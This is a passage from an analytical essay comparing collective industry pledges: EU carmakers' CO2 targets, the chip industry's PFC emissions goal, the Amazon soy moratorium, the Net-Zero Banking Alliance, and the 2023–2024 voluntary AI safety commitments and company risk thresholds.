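| 2006 | 160.8 | 162.5 | 165.4 | 161.3 |
| 2007 | 158.1 | 160.5 | 161.3 | 158.7 |
| 2008 | 153.3 | 154.8 | 150.8 | 153.5 |

ACEA missed its target by 13.3 g. Its members had made about 71% of the cut they promised from the 1995 level of 186 g. In earlier years the Commission had adjusted the figures by 0.7% for a change in the test procedure, but the same adjustment would change this result by only about 1 g.

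The interim target gave little warning that progress would fall short. ACEA had named a range of 165–170 g for 2003, while insisting that this was not a commitment "of any sort". Its emissions were within that range by 2001 and below it in 2003. Reaching 140 g then required a fall of 4.7 g a year, but over the next four years emissions fell by 1.4 g a year. Progress slowed, although ACEA had predicted that it would start slowly and then speed up. The first joint progress reports had already found that all three associations needed to do more to reach 140 g, according to a European Parliament summary. But because ACEA had met its interim target, the Commission had little ground for carrying out its threat while there was still time to reach the goal.

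Some of the gains from better engines probably went into bigger and faster cars. The average power of new cars rose from 77 kW in 2002 to 84 kW in 2008, and cars made by ACEA members gained 30 kg between 2004 and 2008. Buyers pay for power and size, so a carmaker that limited them when its rivals did not would have risked losing sales.

ACEA could hardly blame its rivals for its own failure to reach 140 g. Between 2000 and 2008, JAMA cut its average by 26 g and KAMA by 35 g, against 17 g for ACEA, although JAMA and KAMA had started from a higher level. In 2009 JAMA's average fell by a further 11.2 g and KAMA's by 9.7 g, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2010)655* (2010). That put them at about 144 g and 141 g, both below ACEA's 146 g, but all three associations missed the target.

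The official reports do not show how much emissions differed among ACEA's own members, because ACEA had insisted on anonymity, but national averages give a rough idea. In 2008 new cars averaged 140.1 g in France and 144.7 g in Italy, whose own makers sell many small cars, compared with 164.8 g in Germany and 173.9 g in Sweden, whose makers sell heavier ones. Some ACEA members had probably reached 140 g or come very close while others were well above it, but because the pledge was collective, all of them failed to meet it.

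### A target for each maker

In 2007 the Commission concluded that the industry had made progress towards 140 g, but that the EU would not reach 120 g by 2012 without further measures. Two years later EU lawmakers adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009), which gave each maker a legal limit of its own. For 2012 to 2015, the limit depends on the mass of each car, *M*, in kilograms:

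Permitted CO2 (g/km) = 130 + 0.0457 × (*M* − 1,372)

A car of 1,372 kg may therefore emit 130 g. The limit rises or falls by about 4.6 g for every 100 kg above or below that weight. A maker may sell cars that exceed their individual limits as long as the average emissions of its fleet stay within the average of those limits.

The formula sets how much each maker should cut, which ACEA's pledge had left open. For example, two imaginary makers have equal sales, one of heavy cars and one of light cars. Their joint average is 153 g and must fall to 130 g. Three possible rules would achieve this.

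| | Heavy-car maker | Light-car maker |
|---|---|---|
| Average mass | 1,672 kg | 1,072 kg |
| Emissions now | 170 g | 136 g |
| Same limit for both | 130 g (24% cut) | 130 g (4% cut) |
| Same percentage cut | 144.4 g (15% cut) | 115.6 g (15% cut) |
| Mass formula | 143.7 g (15.5% cut) | 116.3 g (14.5% cut) |

The light-car maker would prefer the same limit for both, and can fairly argue that a gram of CO2 does the same damage whichever car emits it. The heavy-car maker can reply that a limit of 130 g would force it to abandon much of its range, while its rival would have to change very little. An equal percentage cut, which might seem a compromise, would penalize early effort, because a maker that had already improved its engines would have to cut by the same percentage as one that had done nothing.

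In this example the mass formula gives nearly the same result as an equal percentage cut, but it ignores a firm's past emissions. Two makers whose cars weigh the same get the same limit, so the one that has already improved its engines has less to do. Anyone with the registration data can also work out each maker's limit.

The formula weakens the reward for making cars lighter. If a maker takes 100 kg out of its cars, its limit falls by 4.6 g, so the change helps it comply only if its average emissions fall by more than that. If every maker's cars grew heavier, all the limits would rise, and the industry could miss 130 g while every firm obeyed the law. To address this, the Regulation updates the reference mass, initially 1,372 kg, from 2016 onward.

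Makers that exceed their limits pay a fine for every car they register. From 2012 to 2018 the rate was €5 for the first gram of excess, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. From 2019 every gram cost €95. Only 65% of a maker's cars counted in 2012, rising to 100% from 2015.

Makers can also form a pool, which the Regulation treats as a single manufacturer. Suppose the heavy-car maker sells 500,000 cars and exceeds its limit by 4 g. It would owe €140 per car, or €70 million. If the light-car maker sells as many cars and beats its limit by 4 g, a pool of the two would be exactly on target and owe nothing. The heavy-car maker would gain from any pooling deal that cost it less than €70 million, and the light-car maker would earn money for beating its limit. A pool has a collective target too, but its members choose one another and face a fine if they miss it.

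### The chip makers' pledge

Chip factories use perfluorinated compounds (PFCs) and related gases to etch circuits onto silicon wafers and clean their machines' chambers. Between 10% and 80% of the gas may pass through the machines into the air. On average, these gases have about 10,000 times the warming effect of CO2 over a century, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

The chip industry formed the World Semiconductor Council, a body of national and regional chip associations, in 1996, mainly to deal with trade. According to EPA's *International Activities*, the council announced in April 1999 that its members would cut PFC emissions to at least 10% below their 1995 level by the end of 2010. Its members were then the associations of the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies made more than 90% of the world's semiconductors.

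Korean and Taiwanese firms had used almost no PFCs in 1995, so a cut from that year's level would have been close to a ban. The council therefore let Korea measure its cut from 1997 levels and Taiwan from the average of 1997 and 1999. Like the adjustment for mass in the car formula, these baselines made a common target acceptable to firms in very different positions, but they applied to whole regions rather than individual companies.

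By 2010 the members had cut their emissions by 32%, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Industry Exceeds Goal to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2011). The World Semiconductor Council's *22nd WSC Joint Statement* (2018) repeats the figure. The American association also reported a 31% fall for US firms since 1995. European firms cut theirs by 41% over the same period, according to the Electronic Specifier's *European fluorinated greenhouse gas emissions cut by 42%* (2021). All these figures come from the industry itself.

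The semiconductor target covered total emissions, although the industry was growing quickly. The carmakers had promised only to lower emissions per kilometre, so they could have kept their pledge even as sales and traffic rose. *Estimating the Impact of Migration to Asian Foundry Production*, a 2004 paper by Bartos, Lieberman and Burton that EPA posted online in 2016, projected each region's emissions in 2010 if chip firms took no measures, and compared them with the target. In its main scenario, Japan would need to emit 59% less than projected, Europe 82%, the United States 84%, South Korea 88% and Taiwan 95%. These percentages overstate what the pledge demanded, since firms would have saved some gas without it, but they show how much more the same 10% cut can require of some regions than others.

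### Why one industry succeeded

Olson's argument about group size implies that the industry with fewer firms should do better, but here the industry with more firms did. ACEA had eleven carmakers, while the US chip association alone represented 21 manufacturers in its agreement with EPA. The expected pattern appears only within the car industry, where Korea's few makers came closest to 140 g.

Better measurement does not explain the difference either. The car figures came from government registration data, but each chip maker in the United States sent a yearly estimate of its emissions of each gas to a third party the companies had chosen, according to EPA's *Supporting Statement* (2009). Firms based their estimates on guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate.

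The Semiconductor Industry Association's *GAMS Outcomes* describes an error in the chip data that the council reported for its next goal. In 2014 one region found that it had submitted wrong figures, and correcting them turned a slight rise in emissions per unit of wafer area since 2010 into a fall of 7.1%. The document also warned that US emissions would probably appear to rise when American firms switched to EPA's reporting rules. An error of similar size in the 2010 result would not have erased the 22 percentage points by which the council beat its target, but the exact figure of 32% deserves some caution. EPA has tracked emissions from individual factories since the partnership with industry ended in 2010, according to its *Semiconductor Industry*.

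The threat of regulation fits the facts a little better, though not as one might expect, since the carmakers missed their target despite an explicit threat of legislation. EPA's *Benefits of Established Industrial Partnerships* (2002) lists a "friendlier process" among the advantages of the agency's programme with American chip makers. A threat against a whole industry has the same weakness as a collective pledge, because a single maker can do little to avert the law and will have to obey it in any case.

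Average emissions from new cars began to fall faster once a law was close. They dropped by about 1.9 g a year between 2000 and 2007, by 5.2 g in 2008 and, according to the European Commission (2010), by 7.9 g in 2009. But other things also changed in those years. The financial crisis cut new registrations by 8% in 2008, although buyers had not simply switched to small cars, since average engine power stayed the same and average mass fell only slightly. France introduced a subsidy for low-emission cars and a charge on high-emission ones in January 2008, and its average fell by 9.3 g that year. The approaching law probably helped, but these figures don't isolate its effect.

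Cost is the most convincing explanation. Chip makers redesigned processes to use less gas and fitted devices that remove it at the machine. The industry's 2011 announcement mentioned "substantial investments" but gave no sum. Some measures may have paid for themselves, and EPA's *Join the Program* told companies that they "may save money along the way". The later cuts were harder. EPA reported significant advances in controlling emissions from the machines that deposit thin films on wafers, but said considerable work remained to find economical ways to reduce emissions from etching.

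A buyer also can't tell whether a chip came from a factory with low PFC emissions, so a chipmaker could cut them without offering a worse product, whereas a carmaker that gave up weight and power could not. The chip industry had also written its target into its technology roadmap, the shared forecast that guides manufacturers and their suppliers. Bartos and his co-authors expected this to shape the market for equipment that reduces emissions. A pause in AI training would be closer to the car case, because a developer that pauses gives up capability its customers pay for.

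The chip makers' target may also have been too easy. They beat it by so much that they could also have met a goal of 25%. With only two industries to compare, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from low costs and how much from the easy target.

### Makers outside the council

The growth of non-members cannot explain why one industry kept its pledge and the other did not. ACEA members accounted for 81% of new cars registered in the EU in 2008, and members of ACEA, JAMA and KAMA together accounted for over 99%. Carmakers collectively missed the 140 g target even though almost all of them had signed up to it. The chip industry had more non-members, but its members still met their goal because it counted only their own emissions.

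Chipmakers outside the pledge did affect how much it could achieve. According to Bartos and colleagues, non-members had less than 10% of world manufacturing capacity in the late 1990s, but industry databases indicated almost 20% by 2005, with much of the growth in China, Malaysia and Singapore. In the mildest of the paper's three scenarios, non-members that took no measures would emit 6.6 million tonnes of carbon equivalent in 2010, more than the 5.7 million tonnes that the council's members had allowed themselves. World emissions could therefore have reached 12.3 million tonnes, 72% above the 1995 total, even if every member kept the pledge.

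Moving factories abroad even made the target easier to meet. If the United States had kept its 2000 share of world capacity, it would have had to cut its projected emissions by 87%. In the scenario with the fastest growth in China, the required cut fell to 77%, because more of the production and its emissions had moved elsewhere. The members also could not have made up for non-members' emissions by cutting more themselves, because even in the mildest scenario they would have had to cut 28.8 million tonnes from projected emissions of 28.0 million.

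The remedy was to bring the outsiders into the council. China's association joined in June 2006, but Bartos, Kshetry and Burton (2007) pointed out in *Modelling China's Semiconductor Industry Fluorinated Compound Emissions* that it had no limit on its emissions. They projected that without controls China's emissions would reach between 6.8 and 15 million tonnes by 2020, compared with 4.3 million for all the original members combined if they met their target. A Chinese target of 10% below the 2005 level would reduce China's 2020 emissions to 0.9 million tonnes.

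In 2011 the World Semiconductor Council, which now included China, adopted a different kind of goal. Members would use the best available practices in new factories, and they expected this to lower emissions per square centimetre of wafer by 30% between 2010 and 2020. The council also extended its reporting to factories that members' companies ran outside its regions, so firms could no longer reduce their reported emissions by moving production to Singapore or Malaysia.

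The new goal covered more of the industry but was less demanding. Even if emissions per unit of wafer output fell by 30%, total emissions would rise if output grew by more than about 43%. A fixed cap would have been hard on China, though, because its industry was expanding from a small base, while the older members had done much of their growing before they accepted a limit. Fifteen years later, the council still had the same six members, which did not include the associations of Singapore and Malaysia (World Semiconductor Council, 2026).

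## The Amazon soy moratorium

In July 2006 the companies that bought most of the soy grown in the Brazilian Amazon agreed not to buy it from newly cleared land. The moratorium came closer to a joint halt than the carmakers' or chip makers' targets did, because every signatory promised to stop the same practice at the same time. It lasted almost 20 years. Most of the traders left in early 2026, when staying began to cost them tax benefits.

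### How the pact worked

The pressure on the grain traders came from their customers. In 2006 the environmental group Greenpeace published a report blaming soy, and the restaurants and supermarkets that sold meat from soy-fed animals, for the destruction of Amazon forest. According to Mongabay's *Amazon soy moratorium defeating deforestation or greenwash diversion* (2017), McDonald's, Walmart and other food companies contacted the big traders and began talks with Greenpeace. Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues (2026) write in *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon* that the campaign nearly set off a widespread boycott, especially in Europe.

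Two trade associations, Abiove for the vegetable oil industry and Anec for grain exporters, responded with a two-year ban on buying soy from newly deforested land. Together they accounted for 90% of the trade in Amazon soy (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, 2020). The parties renewed the ban every year or two until 2016, when they made it indefinite. According to AP's *Brazil soy industry’s exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur* (2026), they understood that it would stay in force until the members agreed it was no longer necessary.

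The moratorium originally applied to soy from land cleared after 24 July 2006. The parties later moved the date to 22 July 2008 to match Brazil's revised Forest Code of 2012. The change simplified enforcement, but it also allowed soy from land that farmers had cleared during the moratorium's first two years.

A trader that refused soy from newly cleared land on its own would have lost supply without saving much forest. If it handled 20% of the region's crop, a farmer who had cleared new land could still sell to the companies that handled the other 80%, and they would gain the soy that the first trader turned away. If traders with 90% of the market refused together, the farmer would have to find a buyer among the remaining 10%, and the traders who refused wouldn't lose the soy to one another. Many farmers also depended on the traders for credit.

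Each trader could still gain by buying banned soy in secret, so the pact needed a way to catch violations. A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies ran the checks:

1. Each year the group commissioned maps of the soy fields in the Amazon.
2. It compared new fields with the government's satellite record of deforestation.
3. It used the government's register of rural properties, along with field visits, to link violations to particular farms, and put those farms on a list.
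4. Traders had to consult the list and stop buying from the farms on it. Independent auditors reviewed each trader's suppliers every year.

Rausch reports in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium* that the working group checked only clearings larger than 25 hectares in municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of soy. Those municipalities contained 98% of the soy area in 2018/19, but a farmer could escape notice by clearing a smaller patch. A yearly check suited soy because a cleared field stays visible from space. The group found only 64,316 hectares of soy in violation, 1.4% of all soy grown in the Amazon.

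Unlike the carmakers' pledge, the soy pact held each trader responsible for its own purchases, so a breach by one company did not mean that all of them had failed.

### How much forest it saved

Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84% between 2004 and 2012, from 27,800 to 4,500 square kilometres a year. The decline began before the moratorium, and the government was also creating reserves, raising penalties and restricting credit for farmers who broke forest rules. The moratorium can therefore explain only part of the decline.

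Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues (2015) found in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* that nearly 30% of soy expansion in the Amazon replaced forest in the two years before the pact. By 2014 the share was about 1%, although soy had spread over another 1.3 million hectares. They compared this with the Cerrado, the savanna region next to the Amazon, where the moratorium does not apply. There, 11–23% of each year's soy expansion between 2007 and 2013 replaced native vegetation.

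Gibbs and her co-authors also compared the moratorium with Brazil's Forest Code. In Mato Grosso, the state that grows 85% of Amazon soy, at least 627 soy farms cleared forest illegally during the moratorium, but traders excluded only 115 for violating it. They concluded that farmers were about five times as likely to violate the Code as to violate the moratorium. This ratio overstates how well the moratorium worked relative to the Code, because the Code covers a whole farm and the moratorium covers only the part where soy grows.

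Neither comparison gives a baseline for total deforestation. If soy farmers took over old pasture and ranchers cleared forest for new pasture, the share of soy grown on newly cleared land would fall even if total deforestation stayed the same.

Heilmayr and colleagues estimated the baseline from satellite data. They laid a grid of points two kilometres apart over the farming frontier and recorded whether and when each forested point lost its trees between 2002 and 2016. Their main analysis used about 280,000 points and made three comparisons at once: before and after 2006, the Amazon against the neighbouring Cerrado, and land suitable for soy against unsuitable land. All the points lay in the Legal Amazon, an administrative region that includes part of the Cerrado, so many of the same government policies applied to both the Amazon and Cerrado points.

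On land suitable for soy, the yearly deforestation rate fell by 0.70 percentage points more in the Amazon than in the Cerrado. Any other change that favoured the Amazon, such as tougher policing, should have had a similar effect on land unsuitable for soy, but there the Amazon's rate fell by only 0.13 points more. The difference between the two figures, 0.57 points, is hard to explain by such a change. The full model, which fits all the data together, gives an estimate of 0.66 points, with a margin of error of 0.32.

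After 2006, the Amazon lost about 1.1% of its soy-suitable forest each year. By this estimate, it would have lost almost 1.8% a year without the moratorium. Over its first decade, the moratorium prevented 35% of the deforestation that would otherwise have occurred on this land, or about 18,000 square kilometres (range 9,000 to 27,000). It accounted for about a quarter of the fall in deforestation there since the early 2000s.

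The effect depended on monitoring. Heilmayr and colleagues compared land suitable for soy in Mato Grosso and Pará according to whether the working group checked the area and whether the farm was in the government's property register.

| Land covered by the moratorium | Estimated change in yearly deforestation rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No monitoring, no registration | −0.16 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |
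| Monitoring only | −1.14 |
| Registration only | −1.15 |
| Monitoring and registration | −1.53 |

Registration without the moratorium had no significant effect either. Some farmers may have registered so they could sell to the traders, so the table doesn't isolate the register's effect. It does suggest that the traders' promise would have achieved little without public records linking cleared land to its owner.

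### Whether the clearing moved elsewhere

Critics of the pact suspected that it had merely displaced deforestation. Farmers could have planted soy in the Cerrado instead or cleared Amazon forest for another crop, and ranchers who lost pasture to soy could have cleared forest for new pasture. Displacement into the Cerrado would also inflate the 35% estimate by adding to deforestation in the region used for comparison.

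Heilmayr and colleagues tested each possibility. Soy-suitable land in the Cerrado close to the Amazon, where displaced farmers might be expected to go first, did not lose forest faster than land further away. This comparison would not detect an increase spread evenly across the Cerrado, but they also found no relative rise in deforestation on the Cerrado's soy-suitable land. In the Amazon, clearing for uses other than soy did not rise significantly, and soy farms did not clear more land for other purposes than farms in the Cerrado did. The researchers could not rule out more distant effects and made no claim about deforestation worldwide.

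In the court battle over the pact, the farm lobby relied on a study by the Brazilian Institute of Competition and Innovation that claimed the moratorium had not reduced deforestation. Repórter Brasil's *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026) cites specialists who say the study's method was flawed. The 2020 estimate is better evidence because it held up under several alternative models, but its margin of error allows an effect as small as 19%.

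### The farmers' case and the reply

Brazilian law requires farmers in the Amazon to preserve 80% of their land and lets them clear the rest. A farmer with 1,000 hectares of forest could legally clear 200. But if the farmer did so after July 2008 and planted soy there, most of the region's soy traders would stop buying from the farm. Farmers felt that a group of companies, many of them multinationals, had overridden a law passed by Brazil's own legislators. The farmers bore much of the cost, but the working group that drew up the list of violators consisted of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies.

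Aprosoja, the soy growers' association, argues that the pact hides anticompetitive practices by the big traders and harms small and medium-sized farmers, according to Tribuna do Paraná's *STF julga leis que restringem incentivos a empresas da moratória da soja*. Dias Toffoli, a Supreme Court justice, agreed that the pact hurts smaller farmers but not large ones. He also doubted that it protects the environment, because the owner can grow something else on the same land, TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja* reports.

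The pact's defenders can reply that few soy farmers had a legal right to clear more forest. Gibbs and colleagues found that only 2% of the soy farms they mapped in Mato Grosso had enough forest left to satisfy the Code, so almost any further clearing would have been illegal. Farmers also had room to expand without clearing forest, because the Amazon had more than six times as much suitable, already cleared land as they had planted with soy in 2014. In the municipalities tracked by the moratorium, the soy area grew by 344% between 2009 and 2022, according to figures from the conservation group Imaflora reported by AP. But farmers who did have the right to clear land still lost the chance to profit from it.

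de Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner (2026), in *Reviver a Moratória da Soja*, admit that the pact has loopholes but would close them rather than end it. They object to the idea that protecting the environment is the state's responsibility alone. The farmers' strongest point survives this reply, however. Any single trader may turn down soy it doesn't want, but a joint refusal by companies with 90% of the market leaves a farmer almost nowhere else to sell. That same market share is what made the pact effective.

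### The charge of collusion

On 18 August 2025 investigators at CADE, Brazil's competition authority, opened a case against Abiove, Anec and 30 trading companies. They argued that competitors had used the working group to agree on conditions for buying soy, and that this harmed exports. All About Feed's *Brazil soy pact overturned trade impact seen as limited* quotes CADE as calling the pact "private self-regulation without legal provision." Companies faced fines of up to 20% of a year's turnover.

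CADE also ordered the working group to stop its audits, stop sharing commercial information and take its documents offline while the case continued. Each trader could still have refused soy from cleared land, but it would have lost its way of checking whether its rivals did the same. Swissinfo's *Sustainable soy* points out that companies acting separately would also duplicate each other's work and cover a much smaller area.

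The authority's concern had some basis. According to CADE, Carlos Jacques, the commissioner who reported on the case to its tribunal, argued that sharing details of suppliers and sales volumes can weaken competition even if nobody discusses prices. Buyers who know where their competitors get their soy may find it easier to avoid bidding against each other. An independent body could have collected the data and told traders only which farms to avoid, but this would not have resolved the complaint that traders were jointly refusing to buy from those farms.

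A federal court suspended the order within days, according to Lefosse's *Soy Moratorium* (2026), a law firm's account of the case. On 30 September CADE's tribunal upheld the order but postponed it to 1 January 2026. Before that date arrived, Flávio Dino, the Supreme Court justice in charge of a related case, suspended all court and administrative proceedings about the moratorium, in a decision published as STF's *ADI 7774 TPI / MT* (2025). (STF is the Portuguese abbreviation for the Supreme Court.)

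### The tax law and the traders' exit

The related case concerned a tax law that proved more damaging. In 2024 Mato Grosso barred companies from receiving tax benefits or public land if they joined agreements that restricted farming more than the law did. The law's sponsor, Paulo Araújo, wanted companies in such moratoria to "face legal consequences", according to *Inicial ADI 7774* (2025), the petition against the law. Dino first suspended the law, but then let the ban on benefits take effect from 1 January 2026. He reasoned that a state need not grant new tax benefits to companies that demand more than the law requires, according to STF's *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT* (2025).

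Estimates of the money at stake differ widely. The president of the Mato Grosso growers' association told AP that companies in the pact received about 4 billion reais ($743.5 million) a year, citing state estimates. *STF julga regra que tirou tradings com R$ 4,7 bilhões da Moratória* (Machado da Costa, 2026) puts the traders' benefits at 4.7 billion reais in total from 2019 to 2024. If the money were spread evenly over 30 companies, each would have received about 133 million reais a year by the first estimate and about 26 million by the second.

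Abiove, whose members include Cargill, Bunge, Cofco, Amaggi and JBS, announced in early January 2026 that it was withdrawing from the moratorium. No participant formally declared the moratorium over, but André Lima, the Environment Ministry's secretary for deforestation control, said he understood that it had ended. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) confirms that most traders ended their commitments early that year.

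On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the tax law and a similar one from Rondônia, and declared the moratorium constitutional. Dino argued that traders may adopt a stricter buying policy and that a state may set conditions for its tax benefits. Only the court's president, Edson Fachin, would have struck down the tax laws, arguing that states should not use taxes to penalise companies for protecting the environment. Six justices found the moratorium valid, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja*. Toffoli and two others thought CADE should decide that question.

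AP's *Court deals major blow to Amazon soy moratorium* (2026) reports that Angela Barbarulo, Greenpeace Brazil's legal coordinator, saw an apparent contradiction in the ruling. The two parts of the ruling are legally compatible, because the right to keep the pact does not include a right to tax breaks for doing so. In practice, though, the traders had already left the pact to protect their tax benefits when they won the right to keep it.

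The court also ordered an end to the cases against the moratorium. CADE's tribunal dismissed its case in September without ruling on the merits and closed it permanently on 7 October, according to Lefosse. By December 2026 the moratorium was therefore lawful, but most of its signatories had left. Abiove had referred to it in the past tense after the August ruling, and the Mato Grosso growers had promised to fight any successor. Traders still face penalties for buying soy from illegally deforested land. A study in *Science* cited by AP projected that the end of the moratorium could cause up to 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over the next decade.

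### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks left a joint climate pledge at about the same time, but they had promised each other much less. The UN Environment Programme's finance initiative launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 with 43 banks. It later grew to more than 140 banks, which held about 40% of the world's banking assets. Each member pledged to align the emissions it financed through loans and investments with net zero by 2050, and to set interim targets for 2030 or earlier.

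Those pledges covered each member's own conduct. The members shared guidelines for setting and reporting targets, but they did not agree on a list of customers they would all refuse. A bank that turned down an oil company could therefore lose the business to another member. The soy traders had solved this problem by all refusing to buy from the same farms.

In October 2022, 19 US state attorneys general demanded information from the country's six largest banks about their membership in the alliance. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the election, and the other five had left by early January 2025. Large Canadian and Japanese banks left over the next few months. In April, the remaining members voted to drop the requirement to align their targets with limiting global warming to 1.5 °C, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. The alliance stopped operating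 in October 2025 after a vote of its members, and its guidelines remained available for voluntary use.

### Whether the members were released

Barclays said it left because most of the global banks had gone and the alliance no longer had the membership to support its transition. That is a fair reason to leave an organisation, but not to abandon a climate target, since no bank had made its own target conditional on the others staying. HSBC said when it left that it remained committed to net zero by 2050, but Wells Fargo dropped its target for financed emissions within months of leaving. The law had not released either bank from its commitments, because the attorneys general had investigated membership but had not obtained a ban on it.

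The soy traders had a better reason to cite their rivals' behaviour, because one trader's refusal to buy soy from deforested land saved forest only as long as most other buyers refused too. A trader that stayed after the others left would have given up tax benefits and supply while protecting little forest. But only the last companies to leave can use this excuse, since the first ones left before their rivals had.

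The law did not release the traders from the pledge either. The Mato Grosso law made membership expensive but did not forbid it, and CADE's order was suspended when Abiove withdrew. The possible fine if the case resumed was a serious reason for caution, but traders that left to keep their tax benefits made a financial choice. The 2016 understanding allowed the pact to end once its members agreed that it was no longer necessary, and the loss of tax benefits did not make it unnecessary.

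One company's exit can also make others more likely to leave. When signatories buy 90% of a region's soy, a farmer who clears forest can sell to only 10% of the market. If signatories that make a third of those purchases leave, the farmer can sell to 40%. The remaining signatories then save less forest and lose more soy to their competitors. A conditional pledge could release everyone once the signatories' share of purchases fell below a stated level, but until then each firm that left would be breaking its pledge.

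## The joint AI safety pledges of 2023 and 2024

The AI companies that made the first joint safety pledges signed the same texts but, unlike the soy traders, left each company to decide what it would refuse to do. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to a second text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu AI of China.

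### What the companies promised

The July and Seoul texts consist almost entirely of pledges about the firms' own conduct. The July text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and a policy database reproduces the Seoul text as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The table sorts the main pledges.

| Text | What each company undertook | Type |
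|---|---|---|
| White House | Have its own staff and outside experts try to make its models do harm ("red-teaming") | Own conduct |
| White House | Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers someone needs to run a copy of a model | Own conduct |
| White House | Publish reports on its new models' abilities and limits | Own conduct |
| White House | Join or set up a forum for developing shared safety standards | Own conduct, but needs other members |
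| White House | "Work toward" sharing information about risks among companies and governments | Effort towards a shared result |
| Seoul | Publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France | Own conduct, with a deadline |
| Seoul | Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Own conduct |
| Seoul | Not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below those thresholds | Own conduct, depending on a finding about its own model |

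Neither text contains a conditional pledge, so a company may not delay until the others start, or quit because another has broken its word. The companies "intend" the White House commitments to last until regulations cover substantially the same issues. Governments control regulation, so a rival cannot end the commitments by cheating. But the text does not assign anyone to decide whether a particular law covers enough of those issues.

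Rivals affect which models the pledges cover. The July text applied its model-specific commitments only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. It was ambiguous whether the frontier was fixed as of July 2023 or would move as rivals released better models. If it was fixed, the commitments would soon cover most new models from the leading companies. If it moved, a company that always came second would never have a model in scope. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, removed the ambiguity by covering any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. The Seoul text tied its scope to the industry again by defining frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer that falls behind can argue that its newest model is exempt.

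### Shared signatures, separate thresholds

The Seoul companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and publishes them in its own framework. A threshold may be based on the model's capabilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model is used, so one company could keep the promise with a test score and another with a number of deaths.

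Under the Seoul pledge, an outsider can compare a company with its own framework, but there is no common limit for judging the industry as a whole. The European carmakers had done the reverse, setting a joint target but none for individual companies.

At the same summit, the governments of 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

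There was a reasonable case for letting companies set their own thresholds first. The science of testing for these dangers was young, as the Seoul text acknowledges, and a threshold that all 16 companies had to accept might have been only as strict as the least willing of them would tolerate. Separate frameworks also let companies try different methods and copy the best. The risk is that a company can always avoid a halt by raising its threshold. The text allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons.

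### What a common threshold would require

Companies would first need to run the same capability test. Suppose two developers both promise not to release a model that can solve more than half of a set of dangerous biology problems. The first lets the model try each problem ten times, and the second lets it try once. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent try will solve about 89% of the problems in the first developer's test (1 − 0.8¹⁰) and about 20% in the second's. The pledge would therefore stop the first developer from releasing a model that the second could release.

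The companies would also need the same measure of risk. xAI's framework refers to misuse that causes more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that caused $10 billion in damage and no deaths would exceed xAI's figure but fall short of OpenAI's. A common threshold would also have to specify how likely a harm must be, as well as how large. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1 billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100 billion have the same expected cost, $100 million, but companies could reasonably disagree about which is worse.

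Finally, somebody other than the developers would have to judge the results. If a model exactly on the limit passed a noisy test half the time, a company that ran the test three times and reported only the best result would pass 87.5% of the time. The soy traders had solved all of these problems with one set of satellite maps, one cut-off date and one working group that listed the offending farms.

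AI developers still had no equivalent in late 2026. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and several Western institutes, listed comparable safety evaluations and checks on whether companies keep their commitments among the work still to be done.

### How companies kept the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, using information that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, and the whole team discussed the rest. The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with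 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Yet only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish what they did. A zero elsewhere may mean that a company broke its word or merely that it kept quiet. The difference matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored nothing, because a company has good reason not to describe its defences to thieves. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company satisfied each of the security indicators, so others could probably disclose more without harm. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, because Palantir has a zero in one place and full marks in another.)

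Commitments that did not apply to a company could inflate its score. Watermarking, which marks images and audio as AI-generated, had the highest average, 92%, but the researchers gave full marks by default to the half of the companies that made no models producing images or audio. Anthropic gained four of its 24 points this way. Without those four indicators, it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77%, instead of 80%. The researchers also thought that weight security made little sense for signatories that mostly do not develop models, so a low score on it may be a poor measure of their behavior.

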